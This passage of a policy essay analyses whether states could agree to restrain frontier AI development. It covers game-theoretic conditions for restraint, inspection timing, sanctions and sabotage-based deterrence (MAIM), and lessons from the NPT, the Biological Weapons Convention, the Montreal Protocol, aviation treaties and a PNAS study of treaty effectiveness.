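Roussel and colleagues' model uses assumptions that favor pausing, namely that a pause removes the danger completely and that a country can still win afterward. They also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, but much of their evidence is open letters, polls and institutions that governments set up in 2023 and 2024. One of their examples is President Biden's order on AI safety, which Trump revoked.

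*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion.

 

The 2025 paper assumes that a country faces the same chance of total loss whether or not it holds back, so only the prize affects its decision. On this view, a greater danger doesn't deter anyone and even widens the range of conditions in which states race towards an outcome they expect to be bad. The disagreement is about whether a state's own restraint makes it safer. Holding back protects nobody if a rival is certain to build a dangerous model next year, but it protects both states if the rival would stop too.

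Katzke and Futerman (2024) think the assumptions usually used to justify racing are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, then a race risks war between great powers as well as loss of control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that racing makes an opponent more likely to race, so a country that races can create the threat it fears.

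### When repeated dealings sustain restraint

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, two states may keep an agreement if cheating today would lose them cooperation later. Let T be what a state gets in each period while it cheats undetected, R what it gets from joint restraint, and P what it gets once both race. The discount factor d, a number below 1, measures how much a government values the next period compared with the present one. It is lower if leaders expect to leave office soon or expect the agreement to collapse anyway.

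Keeping the agreement forever is worth:

R + Rd + Rd² + … = R / (1 − d)

A cheat gets T for k periods, until its rival finds out, and P from then on, because the rival starts racing too:

[T × (1 − d^k) + P × d^k] / (1 − d)

Restraint is at least as good as cheating if:

d^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

In the first table, T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1, so the right side is 0.5. If d is 0.9, d^6 is 0.53 and d^7 is 0.48, so inspectors must find a breach within 6 periods, or half a year if a period is a month.

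Inspection therefore doesn't have to be instant. Inspectors have more time when governments are more patient and when cheating brings a smaller gain. If governments are less patient and d falls to 0.8, inspectors have only 3 periods. With d unchanged, they also have 3 if cheating brings 8 instead of 5, but 10 if it brings 4. Governments can lower a rival's gain from cheating by making themselves harder to hurt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends such resilience, including ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The paper doesn't propose resilience as a way to slow AI, but it would also give inspectors more time.

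The agreement must have no known final period. If it had one, each side would cheat in that period, since no punishment could follow. Neither would then have a reason to comply in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so both would cheat from the start.

### If one breach wins for good

The result fails if a secret project can win before anyone responds, because the cheating state then never receives the lower payoff P. In the example, restraint is worth 30 in total, and a breach that inspectors find after 3 periods is worth about 21. If producing a superintelligence first would be worth 200, a chance of success just above 5% is enough to make cheating the better choice. A government that feared its own superintelligence would value that outcome much less.

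Abraham and colleagues study a game in which AGI may arrive in any period, which ends the game. Until then, each country earns steady returns from ordinary progress. Suppose that racing adds 10 to a country's expected payoff if AGI arrives, but that careful development earns 1 more than racing in each period before then. When countries must choose one policy and stick to it, restraint is stable only if the chance of arrival in each period is below about 9%. Governments therefore have more reason to cheat on an agreement the sooner they expect AGI, and the most reason when they believe it is one training run away.

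The risk that a state will break an agreement is a reason to set limits far below the level negotiators consider dangerous, so that a single breach can't reach that level, but low limits are the hardest to check.

### Punishing a violator

Members could stop selling chips to a violator within days, though its existing chips would keep running. The threat is also unequal, because China can't withhold chips from the United States and would have to retaliate with something else, such as rare earths.

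Cutting off supplies can provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. In 1941 the United States stopped selling oil to Japan, which had bought most of its oil from American suppliers. As reserves ran down, Japan's leaders decided to fight while they still had fuel. A state that lost its chip supply might likewise start the largest training run it could before its hardware became obsolete.

Broader sanctions can hurt more, but they also hurt the countries that impose them. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves and cut much of their trade with it, but Russia continued the war. China's economy is several times larger than Russia's. The United States and China matter most to an AI agreement, and they are also the countries that others would find hardest to punish economically.

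States can act faster through sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a MIRI paper, describes steps that escalate from cyberattacks and poisoning models to destroying data centres or chip factories. States have sabotaged nuclear programmes in similar ways. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. This delayed Iran's programme but didn't settle the dispute. Iran replaced the centrifuges and later enriched far more uranium, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

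### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some strategists think states will threaten sabotage whether or not they sign a treaty. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed a strategy based on this idea with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other would strike back. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend it in these steps:

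- A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate every other state, and might even neutralise their nuclear weapons.
- Its rivals couldn't rely on a promise of peaceful use, and would also suffer if it lost control.
- Frontier data centres are large, hot and hard to bury, and most AI companies have weak security, so rivals could sabotage them.
- Rivals will therefore threaten to do so, and the threat can discourage everyone from trying.

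Proponents of deterring rival AI projects by threatening sabotage would direct the threat mainly at fully autonomous AI research. To make the threat less dangerous, they want governments to discuss which activities would provoke an attack, respond in graduated steps and add verification over time. A state would sabotage a rival's project before it succeeded, so unlike nuclear deterrence, the threat doesn't depend on surviving a first strike or proving who launched one.

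What may be the most damaging objection comes from Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND, who argue that a state would lose about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well try. David Abecassis, one of the researchers behind MIRI's draft agreement, also doubts that an attack would do enough harm to deter a determined state. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such a state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This makes cheating less attractive, but a state that expected a large gain might still cheat.

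States would also have difficulty knowing when to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress would be harder to observe than the deterrence strategy's designers admit. Inspectors with permission to enter a data centre already struggle to tell what its chips are doing, and spies would usually see less. Abecassis worries that automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years. They also argue, correctly, that poor visibility makes any race dangerous, but a policy of attacking on suspicion adds the risk of attacking a harmless project.

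In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether a lead of a few months would be decisive. If it isn't, rivals have less reason to risk a war over it.

Sabotage is also dangerous. Poisoning a training run could leave the victim with a model that misbehaves in ways nobody understands. If companies learn to keep hackers out, missiles may be the only threat left, and striking a data centre in Tennessee or Inner Mongolia would mean attacking a nuclear power's territory. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* points out that great powers facing a large shift in power have sometimes started preventive wars.

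Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a path to verified agreements, because states that can sabotage each other's projects have a reason to bargain. This is plausible. Sabotage would also be less dangerous as a last resort under a treaty, because inspectors could supply evidence and the violator would have a chance to stop. Without a treaty, each government would have to judge alone and in secret whether its rival had gone too far.

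### Four earlier treaties

States have made and broken agreements about dangerous technology before. The dates below count from the start of formal negotiations.

| Treaty | Speed | Compliance | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | About 3 years to signature in 1968, and 20 months more to take effect | Most members complied; Iraq, Libya and North Korea had secret programmes | Inspections, with serious cases going to the UN Security Council |
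| Biological Weapons Convention | About 3 years to signature in 1972, and 3 more to take effect | The Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale | No inspections; members can complain to the Security Council |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone | 9 months to signature in 1987, and 15 more to take effect | Very high, with one large known breach | Limits on trade with non-members, and money for poorer members |
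| Chicago Convention on civil aviation | 5 weeks to signature in 1944, and 28 months more to take effect | Uneven, but airlines from most countries can fly abroad | Other countries can refuse access to their airports |

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Alliances and the cost of a bomb explain part of this, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped. Its inspectors could miss work at undeclared sites, and AI inspectors would have the same problem. In the 1980s the treaty's inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites while Iraq worked on a bomb elsewhere, and the world learned how far it had got only after the Gulf War of 1991. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006, and has not disarmed despite sanctions.

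Nuclear weapons and frontier AI both depend on goods that a few suppliers can withhold, such as uranium equipment and AI chips. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them for the time being, whereas an agreement on AI training would have to bind the two leading countries. Another difference is that a first nuclear bomb doesn't let a country dominate all others, so they still have time to respond to a breach.

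The Biological Weapons Convention is the worst precedent for compliance. The Soviet Union helped to draft it, signed it, and then expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but the government blamed contaminated meat. A defector gave Britain a detailed account of the programme in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Members punished no one under the convention, and talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

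That history is a reason to doubt that states would keep a ban on AI research, which would likewise apply to small laboratories doing work with many legitimate uses. It is less relevant to large training runs, which need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. But states may be more tempted to break an agreement on AI. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 partly because it saw little military use for them, and no government thinks that about frontier AI.

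The Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging case. According to *Lessons for COP30*, it phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances worldwide. Members can tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote that binds all of them, without ratifying a new treaty. Compute thresholds would need the same flexibility because algorithms improve. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for about five years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese government cracked down, and emissions soon fell.

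Five years was soon enough in that case because a factory that makes illegal foam insulation doesn't gain power over other countries. Unlike a training run, the gases also leave a trace in the air that anyone can measure. The chemical companies had substitutes in development and could hope to profit from the switch, whereas AI developers have no substitute for a more capable model.

Aviation is closer to a system of shared safety standards than to a limit on pace. Governments may formally opt out of many international rules, so much of the pressure to comply comes from the need for access to foreign airports. In May 2021 American regulators downgraded Mexico's safety rating, which stopped its airlines from adding flights to the United States. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained the rating in September 2023. The certification plan proposed by Trager and colleagues relies on the same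 kind of pressure. However, an AI developer might get ahead of its rivals by skipping tests, whereas crashes don't help an airline compete. Aviation officials could also learn from decades of accidents whose harm was limited to the people on board and nearby.

### A statistical test of treaties

Four cases can't show what treaties usually do. In 2022 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published a much broader study, led by Steven Hoffman of York University in Canada. Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that his team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. Only 82 reported their results in enough detail for the team to combine them statistically. The analysis covered 53 treaties, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*,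 a Nautilus interview with co-author Mathieu Poirier.

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that trade and finance treaties consistently achieved what their members intended. It reports no measurable benefit overall from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Poirier and Hoffman associate one of these, the Convention on the Rights of the Child, with more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them.

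Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only treaty design feature associated with better results. A treaty counted as having enforcement if a court, committee or other legal authority could impose a specific consequence, such as a fine or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

This evidence counts against an AI agreement that relies only on inspections and published reports. Inspection is still necessary, because members can't punish a breach they haven't found. Governments may also add penalties mostly to agreements they already intend to keep, in which case the penalties explain less of the compliance. And a finding of no effect across a whole policy field can hide a successful treaty, such as the Montreal Protocol.

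Two other results are more encouraging for a deal between the United States and China. Treaties seemed to work better when fewer countries negotiated them, and Poirier mentions fewer than about five. The effects were also strongest around the time of signing. Studies that measured from ratification found much smaller effects, and those that measured from entry into force found none. Poirier thinks the attention and contact during negotiations may matter more than the law that follows. For AI, the comparison with trade is useful only if members can withhold something valuable, such as chips or customers, from a state that breaks the rules.

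### Whether a treaty would come in time

The fourth premise is that diplomacy takes years while AI models improve in months. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took about five years from the first formal talks to entry into force. If algorithms keep improving by a factor of three a year, a compute threshold chosen at the start of five years of talks would be about 240 times too high by the end. Even the Montreal Protocol was not signed until 13 years after chemists had warned about the ozone layer.

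Governments have sometimes reached arms control agreements quickly. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the partial nuclear test ban in less than two weeks, and it took effect that October. They moved this fast because only three governments took part, officials had already argued over the subject for years, and the text left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Scher and colleagues want a draft AI agreement prepared in advance so that negotiators can move quickly too.

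Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. This is the slowest step, but presidents often avoid it by making executive agreements instead. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement this way in 2016, less than a year after negotiations ended. It left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. If China were asked to halt its largest training runs, its government would want to know whether the next American president could allow American runs to restart.
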